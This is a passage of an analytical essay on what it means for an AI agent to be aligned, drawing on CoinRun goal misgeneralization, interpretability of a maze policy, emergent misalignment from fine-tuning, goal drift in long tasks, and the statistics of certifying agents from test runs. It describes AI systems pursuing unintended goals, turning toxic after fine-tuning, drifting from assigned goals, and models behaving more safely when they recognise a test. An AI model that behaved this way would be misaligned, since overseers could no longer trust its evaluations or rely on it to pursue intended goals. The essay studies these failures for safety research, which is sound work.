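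His reply amounts to the lifetime reading, with no tolerance for error. He has a good reason, since a definition that covers every input a model could meet requires an account of what could happen, which people can argue about indefinitely. But another participant returned to the problem of memorization. A model that has memorized the answers to a finite set of questions has perfect loss, yet it doesn't seem intent aligned. If such models are never intent aligned, no objective can be outer aligned, because the models that perform optimally on it will always include a memorizer.

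In CoinRun, the choice of inputs can determine whether the reward counts as outer aligned. Suppose an agent only ever plays levels with the coin at the end. An agent that runs to the wall can then be optimal on every input it gets, just like one that runs to the coin. Hubinger's definition of outer alignment requires *every* optimal model to be intent aligned. If we judge intent alignment on levels with the coin anywhere, the wall-seeking agent isn't intent aligned, so rewarding the agent for the coin isn't outer aligned. If somebody later moves the coin, the wall-seeking agent is no longer optimal and no longer counts against the reward. Whether the reward was right would then depend on what happened after training, although everyone agrees that it was right from the start.

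One solution is to judge intent alignment on the same inputs as optimality. The reward then counts as aligned, but so does the agent that seeks the wall, as long as the coin stays in place. The other solution is to require optimal behavior on inputs the agent could encounter, but this brings back the counterfactual that Hubinger wanted to avoid.

He was clarifying what makes an objective good and wanted to set aside how a model generalizes from limited data, so it would be a mistake to treat his reply as his considered view of when an agent is aligned. The exchange does show that "infinite data" can sound as if it includes every possible input when it includes only those that actually occur.

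### Carlsmith on full and practical alignment

Joe Carlsmith names the two readings separately in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first made public in April 2021). A system is "fully aligned" if no physically possible input would lead it to behave in a misaligned way. It is "practically aligned" if none of the inputs it will actually receive would do so. He adds in a footnote that practical alignment is relative to a set of inputs.

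Physical possibility rules out very little. Carlsmith illustrates it with a bridge in Indiana that a nuclear bomb, an asteroid ten kilometers wide and a bolt of lightning all hit in the same millisecond. But he makes full alignment easier to satisfy in several ways. By "inputs" he means information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, so editing the weights is not an input. He compares this to a soldier's loyalty, which need not survive arbitrary brain surgery. The system also doesn't have to share its designers' values completely. It could shut itself down or ask somebody what to do when it meets an input its designers never meant it to handle. On this account, a CoinRun agent that stopped and waited whenever the coin was away from the wall would collect fewer coins but could still be fully aligned.

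His most important concession is to define misaligned behavior as unintended behavior that arises from problems with a system's objectives. If an AI system tries to make money on the stock market and loses it because of a false belief about a share price, its behavior is unintended but not misaligned. Much the same is true of an agent that mistakes a painted decoy for a coin. We can therefore use the all-inputs reading to call the wall-seeker misaligned without saying the same of every agent that some strange level might fool.

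But this concession makes it harder to keep the definition purely behavioral. To apply it, we have to know whether a failure came from the agent's objectives, and we may not be able to tell from the agent's behavior. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to attribute failures to objectives, and he doubts that the distinction between these failures and others will always be deep. He suggests that, if necessary, we could stop talking about alignment and ask about unintended or catastrophic behavior instead. For the CoinRun agent, that would mean asking how often it misses the coin and on which levels.

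The real CoinRun agent was not practically aligned on the last day of training, even though it had done nothing wrong. It was about to receive levels with moved coins, so there were inputs it would "in fact receive" on which it would misbehave (assuming that the fault lay in its objective). If the researchers had deleted it that evening, it would have been practically aligned. Practical alignment therefore does not support the view that the agent was aligned until the coin moved, although it seems to suit that view.

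Much also depends on whether "will" covers only inputs that come after the moment of asking. The agent in the earlier example plays the old levels on Monday, levels with moved coins on Tuesday and the old levels again from Wednesday. If we count only future inputs, it isn't practically aligned on Monday, because it will face moved coins on Tuesday, but it is on Wednesday, provided that nobody ever moves a coin again. The time-indexed verdict was that the agent is aligned on both days. If we count inputs from the agent's whole life, it was never practically aligned on any of these days.

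Carlsmith words the point differently when he states his main argument at the beginning of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. One premise concerns systems that would not seek power in unintended ways on any of the inputs "they'd encounter if deployed." A system that its developers delete receives no further inputs, but we can still ask what it would have encountered. Under this wording, a system is not safe by definition just because nobody deploys it. Judging whether it is safe does require a description of what deployment would have involved.

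He thinks both properties matter, but writes that practical alignment is what we ultimately care about. Full alignment is desirable because it gives a form of practical alignment that doesn't depend on predicting or controlling the inputs a system will receive. If a system would harm its makers in some physically possible circumstances because of its objectives, he regards that as "at the least, a red flag." A supporter of the retrospective verdict can therefore cite him for the view that an untriggered fault is a reason to worry, but not for the view that only full alignment is real alignment.

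### Safe behavior on the inputs that matter

In an essay from a later series, *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems will end up with strange, inhuman drives that lead to catastrophe on new inputs. Carlsmith accepts that the drives may be strange, but answers that they only need to together produce safe behavior on any dangerous input the AI "is in fact exposed to." He counts an input as dangerous if it gives the AI an option to go rogue, for instance by resisting shutdown.

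This criterion covers fewer inputs than practical alignment, because harmless inputs don't count. The CoinRun agent would meet it trivially, since nothing in the game allows it to go rogue. To apply the criterion meaningfully to CoinRun, we have to pretend that missing a coin is dangerous. Under that assumption, the agent met the criterion in training and failed it in the test.

He draws a comparison with image classifiers. People can construct images that fool these systems but would not fool a human, yet the systems can be reliable enough for ordinary use, even on images unlike those they trained on. The comparison works well for an agent that fails on rare, contrived inputs, but it is less reassuring about the CoinRun agent, which failed after a very ordinary change to a level.

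In the same essay, Carlsmith says that corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to follow instructions and accept correction, is relative to an environment and a level of capability, as is alignment more broadly. He concludes that developers can limit the options a system's environment gives it, as well as work on its motives. A level designer who keeps every coin against the end wall is doing something similar for the CoinRun agent. Carlsmith doesn't treat limiting options as enough. He still wants systems to behave safely on practically relevant inputs outside their training, and he thinks it seems extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to restrain AIs that are smarter than people.

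A commenter on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* uses a chess-playing robot to explain why capability matters. A weak robot that wants to beat you may look only for good moves, while a stronger one with the same objective may work out how to drug your tea. The commenter asks whether an aligned objective has to stay harmless however powerfully an agent pursues it, or only given the abilities and circumstances that will actually be relevant. This extends the choice between possible and actual inputs to include the agent's abilities.

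Carlsmith's definition of full alignment applies to the actual system with its actual abilities. If an input would make the system more capable and lead to misaligned behavior, that input counts against the system. The CoinRun agent is a simpler case because its network is frozen and can't learn from any level, so only the choice of levels affects whether it counts as aligned.

### A worked example

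The following figures are invented to show how much the four readings can differ. Suppose the agent never fails when the coin is at the end and fails 70% of the time when it is anywhere else, and we tolerate a failure rate of up to 5%. If a share $s$ of the levels have a moved coin, the agent fails on a share $0.7s$ of all levels.

The agent passes if 5% of levels in the distribution have a moved coin, because it fails 3.5% of the time, but not if 10% do, because it then fails 7% of the time. It stops passing when the share of levels with a moved coin reaches about 7.1%. A reviewer who expects 7% of coins to be moved and a colleague who expects 8% would therefore disagree about whether the agent is aligned, even though they agree about how it behaves.

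Now suppose that the finished agent plays 1,000,000 episodes on the training levels and then 10,000 in which every coin has moved. It can expect to fail 7,000 times, so its lifetime failure rate is

$$\frac{0\times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.7\times 10{,}000}{1{,}010{,}000}\approx 0.7\%.$$

| Reading | Before any coin moves | After the 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 0%, pass | about 0.7%, pass |
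| Lifetime | about 0.7%, pass | about 0.7%, pass |
| Distribution with 5% moved coins | 3.5%, pass | 3.5%, pass |
| Distribution with 10% moved coins | 7%, fail | 7%, fail |
| All inputs | at least 70% on the worst level, fail | at least 70% on the worst level, fail |

The lifetime pass is hard to take seriously. The agent missed most of the coins over 10,000 consecutive episodes, but its million earlier successes keep its lifetime failure rate low. If it had first played only 10,000 episodes on the training levels, that rate would have been 35%. Its owner could then have lowered the rate to 5% by running the agent on another 120,000 easy levels, without changing its weights.

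The record reading reacts to the change, but very slowly. The agent would have to play about 77,000 levels with moved coins before its overall failure rate exceeded 5%. If we counted only its last 1,000 episodes, we would expect the rate to exceed 5% after about 72 such levels. This is closer to what people mean when they say that the agent became misaligned when the coin moved. But we also have to choose how many episodes to count, and that choice affects when the agent becomes misaligned.

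We could also set the tolerance to zero, as Hubinger and Carlsmith do in their definitions. Successes on easy levels then can't make up for failures elsewhere, and an agent that misses a single coin fails on the lifetime reading. But a much better agent would also fail if it missed one coin, unless we can show, as Carlsmith requires, that the miss didn't come from its objective.

### The verdicts and their costs

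On the record reading, the CoinRun agent was aligned at the end of training. The verdict changes if the agent then meets enough levels where the coin has moved, so this reading supports the time-indexed verdict, with the delay that the example shows. It is the easiest reading to check because everything it counts has already happened. For the same reason, it doesn't cover the agent's behavior on the next level. An agent that has met no levels passes by default, and so does one that has met only levels too easy to reveal anything.

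The lifetime reading doesn't allow an agent to be aligned first and misaligned later, because it gives each agent a single total for its whole lifetime. With a tolerance of zero, the tested CoinRun agents were misaligned from the beginning because they later missed coins. This agrees with the retrospective verdict, but most of that verdict's supporters would reject the reason. They think the agent was misaligned in training because of its dispositions at the time, whereas the lifetime reading bases the judgment on what happened to it later. On that reading, an exact duplicate that nobody tested was aligned.

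A present description can coherently depend on the future. For example, whether a woman of forty is a lifelong teetotaler depends on what she drinks at sixty. People seldom need to know today whether she is one. But they usually ask whether an agent is aligned because they are about to use it, and the lifetime reading gives a final answer only when the agent has no more levels to play.

On the all-inputs reading, the agent was never aligned because it would have run past moved coins all along. This is the reason supporters of the retrospective verdict want, and it applies to the agent's duplicate too. The reading fits the idea of pseudo-alignment, where agreement on past data is not enough. A comment under *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* uses the reading to identify an agent's real goal. We imagine placing the agent in every environment that the laws of physics allow and noting what it does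 in each. A goal counts as the agent's own only if it is consistent with all of this behavior, while goals that fit only the environments we have tested are ones it appears to pursue. If the agent does badly at some goal X after a shift, the explanation may be that it "doesn't care about X and never did."

The commenter supports this with a mathematical result: an experimenter who can vary the environment at will and observe the agent's policy in each one can recover the agent's reward function, up to changes of scale and starting point that don't affect its choices. The commenter acknowledges that the proof assumes a fixed, finite set of states and actions and an agent that always acts optimally. The CoinRun agent does not always act optimally. Changing the picture's contrast was enough to make an agent's abilities fail in CoinRun, and probably no simple goal would make both that behavior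 and the agent's usual run to the right optimal. If the agent's real goal has to fit everything it does, the agent may have had no recognizable goal, not even reaching the right-hand end.

Another participant objects that nobody can really take an agent out of its surroundings and put the same agent into arbitrary new ones, and suggests defining its objective over a limited set of changes to the environment. A game-playing network is easy to separate from its surroundings because its input is only a picture. It is much less clear what would count as the same assistant in a different world if that assistant has years of notes about one user. Limiting the changes avoids this problem, but somebody then has to choose which changes to include, as the distribution reading also requires.

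The all-inputs reading also needs a target that covers every input. In CoinRun, we know what the designers wanted if there is one coin in an unusual place, but it is less clear what they wanted if there are two coins and time to reach only one. Carlsmith notes that designers' intentions may not extend to all the cases we want to judge, such as how a robot should react to an asteroid impact, and he suggests asking instead whether the behavior would be unwanted. In the exchange about infinite data, Hubinger similarly concedes that the original reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and he thinks that outer alignment then starts to break down as a concept. In easy cases, such as the moved coin, one can avoid this problem by saying that the agent was misaligned on every reasonable extension of its designers' wishes.

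Anyone who adopts the distribution reading must accept the distribution-indexed verdict. Most definitions of goal misgeneralization are also relative to a distribution. Shah and colleagues start with two settings of a network's weights that both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data, then distinguish train goals from test goals. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy that acts desirably on its training distribution, and they call its failure on a new distribution goal misgeneralization if its behavior there competently advances an unintended goal. Neither definition requires a view about whether the agent was aligned without qualification.

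If a definition names a distribution, two people can check the same claim and get the same answer. But a small change in the mixture can reverse the verdict, as it did between the reviewers who expected 7% and 8% of coins to be moved. Even a change from 5% to 10% moved coins could count as a shift under the definition in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. An average over the whole mixture also doesn't show where the failures are. An agent that fails on 3.5% of levels might fail occasionally on all of them, or on 70% of the levels with moved coins and no others. Reporting a separate failure rate for each kind of level would distinguish these agents and let readers who expect a different mixture calculate their own total.

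## What can be found inside the agent before the shift

Failure rates describe what the CoinRun agent does on each kind of level, but people who define alignment by motive want to know what it was trying to reach while the coin was still against the end wall. Their version of the retrospective verdict is that it was already trying to reach the right-hand end. Its training runs fit both that goal and the goal of reaching the coin, so the evidence has to come from other levels or from inside the network.

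Researchers could move the coin in a test on the last day of training, early enough to prevent harm, but the result wouldn't be evidence from the training levels. Someone who believes the agent sought the coin until the levels changed can accept every result from changed levels and still deny that any of them shows what the agent sought before the change. To answer that person, researchers would have to identify the agent's goal using levels like those in training.

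### Further experiments on the CoinRun agent

Langosco and colleagues trained agents that differed in how often the coin was randomly placed during training, and counted two kinds of failure. An agent failed through lack of ability if it died or got stuck on a training level. It misgeneralized if it missed a randomly placed coin and reached the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further.

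An agent trained on some levels where the coin had been moved has different weights from the original agent, so its success doesn't show what the original agent was trying to reach. But it does rule out that the original agent failed because this kind of network can't learn to find the coin. The original agent could have learned to do so, but its training never required it.

The comparison with an invisible coin suggested that the original agent, trained by Langosco and colleagues, had a slight tendency to move toward coins, though the replication by Shah and colleagues found no sign of this. If the original agent did have this tendency, its weights already contained it during training, alongside a stronger tendency to go right. A later judgment about whether the agent was aligned before the shift would then be a claim about which tendency was stronger.

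Langosco and colleagues also tested the network's critic, which estimates reward. The training algorithm uses these estimates to adjust the actor, the part that chooses the moves. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than at other stages, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had learned to assign high value to the end of the level, where the coin used to be, while the actor had learned to go right, as its runs through the permeable wall showed.

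This split makes "the agent's goal" ambiguous. The goal could be whatever the actor pursues, since deleting the critic after training would not change how the agent plays. But the critic comes closer to representing what is worth reaching, which is what many people mean by a goal. Or perhaps only the parts have goals and the whole agent has none.

This ambiguity does little to weaken the retrospective verdict that the agent was never aligned. Neither part was directed mainly at the coin, and under a motivational definition, alignment depends only on whether the agent was trying to get what its designers wanted. A defender of the verdict therefore doesn't have to identify the wrong goal. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for predicting the next failure, because an agent that goes right and an agent that stops at walls will fail on different game levels.

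### Separating the coin from the wall

These results all came from levels with moved coins, missing coins or open walls. Langosco and colleagues also examined ordinary training levels, using attribution maps that show how strongly each pixel affects the critic's estimate. The end wall had a large effect on both training and test levels, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally did too. The researchers concluded only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, which might still matter somewhat. Because the maps cover only the critic, they don't show what the actor was responding to.

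Training levels reveal little about whether the network uses the coin or the end wall, because the two always appeared together. Finding out requires testing what the network would do with one and not the other. Researchers can do this in the game by moving the coin. They can also do it inside the network by editing its internal signals, but this puts the network into a state that no training level produced. Even an attribution map is a small version of the same test, since it measures how the estimate would change if one pixel changed slightly and the others didn't.

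Any test of this kind must therefore depart from training conditions, but researchers can keep the change small. It is harder to argue that a few altered pixels changed the agent's goal than that a rearranged level did.

### A maze network with more than one goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed look inside such an agent. It studies a 3.5-million-parameter network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes ignores it and runs toward the top-right corner.

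Mini and colleagues examined about 5,200 mazes in which the cheese lay outside that block and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of them. The researchers then predicted its choice from the distance between the cheese and the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the walking distance from the fork to the cheese. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance mattered even when they accounted for the walking distance, which suggests that the sight of nearby cheese draws the mouse toward it.

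They also found part of the mechanism about halfway through the network, where 11 of the 128 channels track the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The researchers replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with numbers from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze.

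Editing all 11 channels redirected the mouse less reliably than moving the actual cheese, so the network probably has other parts that track cheese. In a separate test, the researchers computed the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference from the network's activity made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They note that after the subtraction, the mouse often behaved as though it couldn't see the cheese. The channels may therefore be better described as representing the cheese's location than a desire for it, although they clearly help steer the mouse there.

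Mini and colleagues relied mainly on mazes unlike those in training, with the cheese moved or removed. Anyone with the weights could have run the same tests on the last day of training. A researcher could presumably also have watched the channels follow the cheese using only training mazes, because the cheese moved around within its block. But those mazes couldn't have shown that the mouse would often abandon cheese far from the corner.

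The results make it less plausible that this network sought only the corner all along, because it contains channels that steer the mouse toward cheese. More likely, it had both tendencies in training, where they led to almost the same squares. In a training maze, the mouse may have headed for the corner until it got close to the cheese and then turned toward the cheese. If so, the network was partly pursuing the goal its designers intended, and whether the mouse went for the cheese depended on the maze.

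### Identifying a goal before testing the agent

Sometimes the mistake is visible in the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a set of simple questions that lead to a move. The agent trained in a small world where the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved, and it solved the task consistently. But the tree showed that the agent had only learned to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall. The researchers then built levels with randomly placed goals and lava to test for the failure.

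This is the clearest case of finding the fault without a shifted test, and reading the tree didn't require running the agent on any levels. The fault could be found because the tree showed that the agent only follows walls and avoids lava, and so isn't looking for the goal square. Reaching the same conclusion about the CoinRun agent would require showing that information about the coin has no influence on the actor, which is much harder in a large network.

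Xu and Rivera, whose work Rajcic and Søgaard discuss, looked for general signs of goals in network activity. They trained classifiers to distinguish networks trained with sparse feedback from networks trained with dense feedback, assuming that sparse feedback produces goal-directedness. Even a perfect classifier of this kind could show only that the CoinRun agent had a goal, not whether the goal was the coin or the right-hand end of the level.

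Brown and Young instead predict an agent's preferences from its training history. They represent the preferences with ten numbers and simulate how training would change them. The method uses one set of 57 fitted settings for 298 agents, although each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. Settings fitted only to agents trained on one goal also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals in sequence.

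Someone could therefore predict how a new agent will behave in unfamiliar mazes without testing it there, but the settings came from testing other agents in such mazes. The prediction is like a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk from her medical history, which can be accurate although the doctor hasn't examined her. It would justify starting with nine-to-one odds on "go right", but it wouldn't be based on anything found inside this particular agent. Brown and Young also tested only one type of network on one type of task, and trained each agent once.

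### When the weights change

The tree-cutting agent is different because it never stops learning. Shah and colleagues placed it on a ten-by-ten grid with ten trees and gave it a point for each tree it chopped. If $n$ trees are left, the chance that a new one appears is

$$r(n)=\max\!\left(10^{-6},\ 0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

The chance that a tree regrows is about 29% with nine trees left and 9% with one, but only one in a million with none. The best policy is therefore to chop less when trees are scarce.

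The researchers measured the agent's "affinity" for trees at various points in training. Affinity is 0 for an agent that moves at random and 1 for one that chops as fast as it can. The agent moved randomly at first and rarely chopped anything. As it improved, its reward rose, but it kept chopping when only one to three trees were left, and it cleared all the trees from most of its environments. After a long period with almost no reward, its affinity when so few trees were left fell to nearly zero. It eventually learned to leave the trees mostly alone until at least seven were standing.

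It can be literally true that the tree-cutting agent "became misaligned" on the retrospective, time-indexed and distribution-indexed verdicts, because its weights changed, and that changed what it would do if it had three trees left. Its recovery was also real, because further training repaired it. The CoinRun agent has not been repaired when it goes back to levels with the coin at the end.

It is less clear that the tree-cutting agent was ever aligned. Early on, it spared the trees because it was bad at chopping them. Shah and colleagues explain that the agent had an incentive to get better at chopping until its reward peaked, so its training was consistent with a range of goals, from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible. If someone had frozen its weights at the peak, we could ask the same question about it as about the CoinRun agent, since it did well with many trees and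 would have done badly with few.

Changing a language model's weights can also make it misaligned. One way to change them is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, usually on a narrow set of examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes the original experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned aligned models on code with security flaws. The models then wrote flawed code, but they also responded to general prompts in toxic and problematic ways. This effect, called "emergent misalignment", did not appear when the code was secure or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational.

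To show that fine-tuning made a model misaligned, researchers have to compare it with the original model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that testing only the fine-tuned model would not separate the faults it already had from the new ones. Its benchmark therefore measures the change in eight kinds of misaligned behavior and pairs each harmful fine-tuning set with a harmless one. CoinRun has no equivalent comparison because the agent is the same before and after the shift.

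Researchers still dispute how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that both misalignment and recovery depend heavily on superficial features of the training examples. The seemingly rapid recovery largely disappeared when they controlled for response length.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the evaluation questions, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict its alignment scores on them afterward. The original model therefore contained information about where fine-tuning would do more damage. But a model can be prone to misalignment under bad training without already being misaligned, just as a person can be at high risk of diabetes without having it, so this finding does not establish the retrospective verdict.

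The CoinRun question also applies to some fine-tuned models. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned on a mix of 20% insecure code and the rest harmless conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned on the standard test, compared with 22.3% when they asked for answers in a format resembling code.

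Dubiński and colleagues also tried to repair models trained on insecure code by fine-tuning them on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models could then pass the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled code. Such a prompt doesn't make the model misaligned in the way the first fine-tuning did, because it doesn't change the model's weights. The dispute is again about which inputs count when judging whether the repaired model is aligned.

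Looking inside these models has so far worked better after they misbehave than before. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity associated with misalignment by comparing each model's aligned and misaligned responses, which requires some misaligned responses first. Three of the five highest-ranked attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) were in the same locations in every fine-tuned model. Researchers might therefore know where to look in a new model before it fails. But Rao and colleagues found that the internal signs of misalignment reported in earlier work don't consistently accompany misaligned behavior, so a warning based on them could easily be wrong.

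### Fixed weights and a growing context

A language model's behavior can also change during a long task without any change in its weights. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told models to maximize profit for a simulated hedge fund while using news and messages to pressure them to reduce emissions instead. They scored drift from 0 (all the money in stocks that served the assigned goal) to 1 (all of it in stocks that served the other goal). Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near 0.

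The researchers then gave the other models a record of 30 steps in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had held to the goal when they started fresh, generally drifted further. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may differ, but the experiment shows that a frozen model's behavior can depend on its history.

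Whether such a model became misaligned depends on whether the record is part of the agent or part of its input. If the record is only input, the model was always disposed to continue a drifting record, and the retrospective argument applies much as it does in CoinRun. If the agent consists of the weights and the record, its internal state has changed, so it can become misaligned even on the view that alignment depends only on internal state. In the hedge fund, the drift passed from one model to another through the record, which is a reason to include the record in the agent. But GPT-5.1 received the same record and recovered, so the weights mattered too.

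*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. This happens mainly with information relevant to the conversation, while the representation of generic information usually stays the same. A researcher who finds an internal sign of a goal at the start of a task therefore can't assume it will mean the same thing a hundred messages later.

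Other studies measure drift from a model's usual assistant persona, which is different from a change of goal. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models' internal activity moved furthest from the persona in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and only slightly in coding. *ContextEcho* (2026), however, finds substantial drift in some models during long coding sessions. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary didn't reliably reverse the drift.

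*Drift No More?* (2025) finds that drift levels off, and that reminding a model of its goal reduces it. When a reminder works, the weights evidently still support pursuing the goal, and the long context was masking that disposition, much as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Someone who defines the agent by its weights could then say that it never lost its original goal, but a user whose assistant had been investing in the wrong stocks might reasonably answer that the assistant she was using had lost it.

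### Results that would favor each answer

For agents with fixed weights, different internal findings would support different answers about motive.

| Answer about the earlier period | Result that would support it | Closest existing result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was misaligned all along | On training levels, changing the coin's internal signal makes no difference to the agent's moves | The wall-following policy in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* |
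| It was aligned then and misaligned later | The coin's signal steers the agent on training levels, and another signal takes over when the coin moves | The cheese-tracking channels that Mini and colleagues found, though mostly with moved cheese |
| It was aligned relative to some inputs only | The same weights predictably pursue the intended goal in some conditions and another goal elsewhere | The distances that predict whether the maze network's mouse goes to the cheese |
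| Its goal was undetermined | A single signal stands for coin and wall together, and no small change separates them | None for the actor; the actor and critic disagree, but in changed levels |

The second and third rows describe similar mechanisms, because a fixed network that switches goals when its levels change also has different goals on different levels. Internal evidence can therefore count against the retrospective verdict without showing which of the other two is right. That depends on whether we call an agent aligned during a period or on a set of inputs.

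The most useful missing experiment would apply Mini and colleagues' method to the CoinRun actor. Researchers could take a frame from near the end of an ordinary training level, find the parts of the network that respond to the coin, and replace their activity with activity from a frame where the coin is further left. If the agent turned back, the coin was probably steering it in training. If it kept running right, that would be some evidence that it had never been trying to reach the coin, provided the researchers had found all the parts that track it. Finding them all is hard, since even 11 channels in the maze network were not all of the relevant ones.

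## What observed behavior can certify

Until somebody runs that experiment, a reviewer deciding whether to approve the CoinRun agent for use has little evidence except its test runs. Suppose the agent collects every coin on 3,000 levels, all with the coin at the end, so she certifies it as aligned, and someone later moves the coins.

If the agent's failure after the shift shows that it was never aligned, then its certificate was always false, and the evaluator who issued it has to retract it for every copy and every user. That includes a studio that always places its coins against the end wall and has never had a problem. The retraction stands until someone retrains the agent.

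Under the distribution-indexed verdict, she could keep a narrower certificate. "Aligned on levels with the coin at the end" is still true after the coins move, but it no longer applies to the levels most people are using. The studio can still rely on it, but everyone else needs a new test. The time-indexed verdict supports a certificate for a period, which would have lapsed when the coins moved.

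If a crane certified to lift five tonnes collapses under eight, its certificate was not wrong. But if it collapses under four because of a crack that was there at the inspection, the inspector has to withdraw the certificate. Similarly, when the agent fails with a moved coin, the reviewer has to withdraw her certificate if it had no limits, but not if she limited it to coins at the end wall. Writing the limits down therefore removes much of the dispute over retraction, though a supporter of the retrospective verdict will still object to the word "aligned" on the narrower certificate.

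Someone who thinks that training behavior doesn't determine the agent's goal would not endorse either version if "aligned" describes what the agent was trying to do. But all sides could endorse a statement about how often the agent collects the coin on a specified kind of level, which test runs can support.

### What 3,000 clean runs show

Let $p$ be the agent's failure rate on levels drawn at random from the tested distribution. If the runs are independent, the chance of 3,000 runs without a failure is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

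$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.1\%.$$

The bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs. It means that an agent with a failure rate above 0.1% would pass such a test less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%, since that probability would depend on what the reviewer believed before the test.

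The reviewer loses this protection if she tests many agents and reports only the one that passed. If twenty agents each fail on 0.1% of levels, the chance that at least one passes all 3,000 runs is about 64%. She also loses it if the runs aren't independent, for example if she tests an agent on the same thirty levels a hundred times each.

The bound applies to the mixture of levels she tested, but it carries over to some other mixtures. Let $\mu(x)$ be the share of levels of type $x$ in the test, $\nu(x)$ their share in use, and $f(x)$ the agent's failure rate on them. If no type becomes more than 20 times as common in use, then

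$$\sum_x \nu(x) f(x)\;\le\; 20\sum_x \mu(x) f(x)\;\le\; 20\times 0.1\% = 2\%.$$

This assumes the failure rate within each type stays the same. It won't if "coin in the middle" covers easy levels in the test and much harder ones in use.

If the test could never have included a type of level, $\mu(x)$ is zero for that type. No multiple of zero limits how common the type can become, so the test gives no bound. The reviewer's 3,000 levels all had the coin at the end, so her results are compatible with the agent missing every moved coin.

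Including a few moved coins helps less than one might hope. Suppose that 0.1% of test levels have a moved coin and the agent fails on 70% of those. Its failure rate in the test is 0.07%, so it passes all 3,000 runs with probability $(1-0.0007)^{3000}$, or about 12%. Other shares give very different results:

| Share of test levels with a moved coin | Expected number in 3,000 levels | Chance that the agent passes every run |
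|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 81% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 12% |
| 1% | 30 | less than one in a billion |

In the 12% of cases where the agent passes, the reviewer would correctly certify a failure rate below 0.1% on the tested distribution. Her certificate would be useless to someone who then moved every coin, because moved coins would be 1,000 times as common as in the test, and the bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 100%.

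She would do much better to choose some of the levels herself. An agent that misses 70% of moved coins has only a 2.7% chance of passing three levels with moved coins, so those three are more likely to expose it than 3,000 levels from the mixture. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* uses formal analysis to reach a similar recommendation. When a task has very many possible states, a finite sample systematically misses rare, high-loss ones, so oversight should concentrate on the parts of the task that matter for safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) likewise treats a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, and considers the 0.1% of cases that failed more informative than a 99.9% benchmark score.

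Choosing levels only works if the reviewer can guess what might go wrong. Random samples from real use can reveal problems that nobody thought of, but only if those problems are common enough. It makes sense to use both methods and calculate a separate bound on the failure rate for each kind of level. If the agent passes 3,000 levels with the coin at the end and another 3,000 with it moved, the reviewer can be at least 90% confident that both failure rates are below 0.1%, and therefore that the overall rate is too for any mixture of the two.

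### Models that can recognize a test

These calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way on a level whether or not anyone is testing it. This is a safe assumption for the CoinRun agent, which receives only a picture of the game. A language model also receives instructions, file names and conversation histories, which may reveal that it is being tested. Großmann describes an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Their scores may therefore have overstated how safe they would be in ordinary use.

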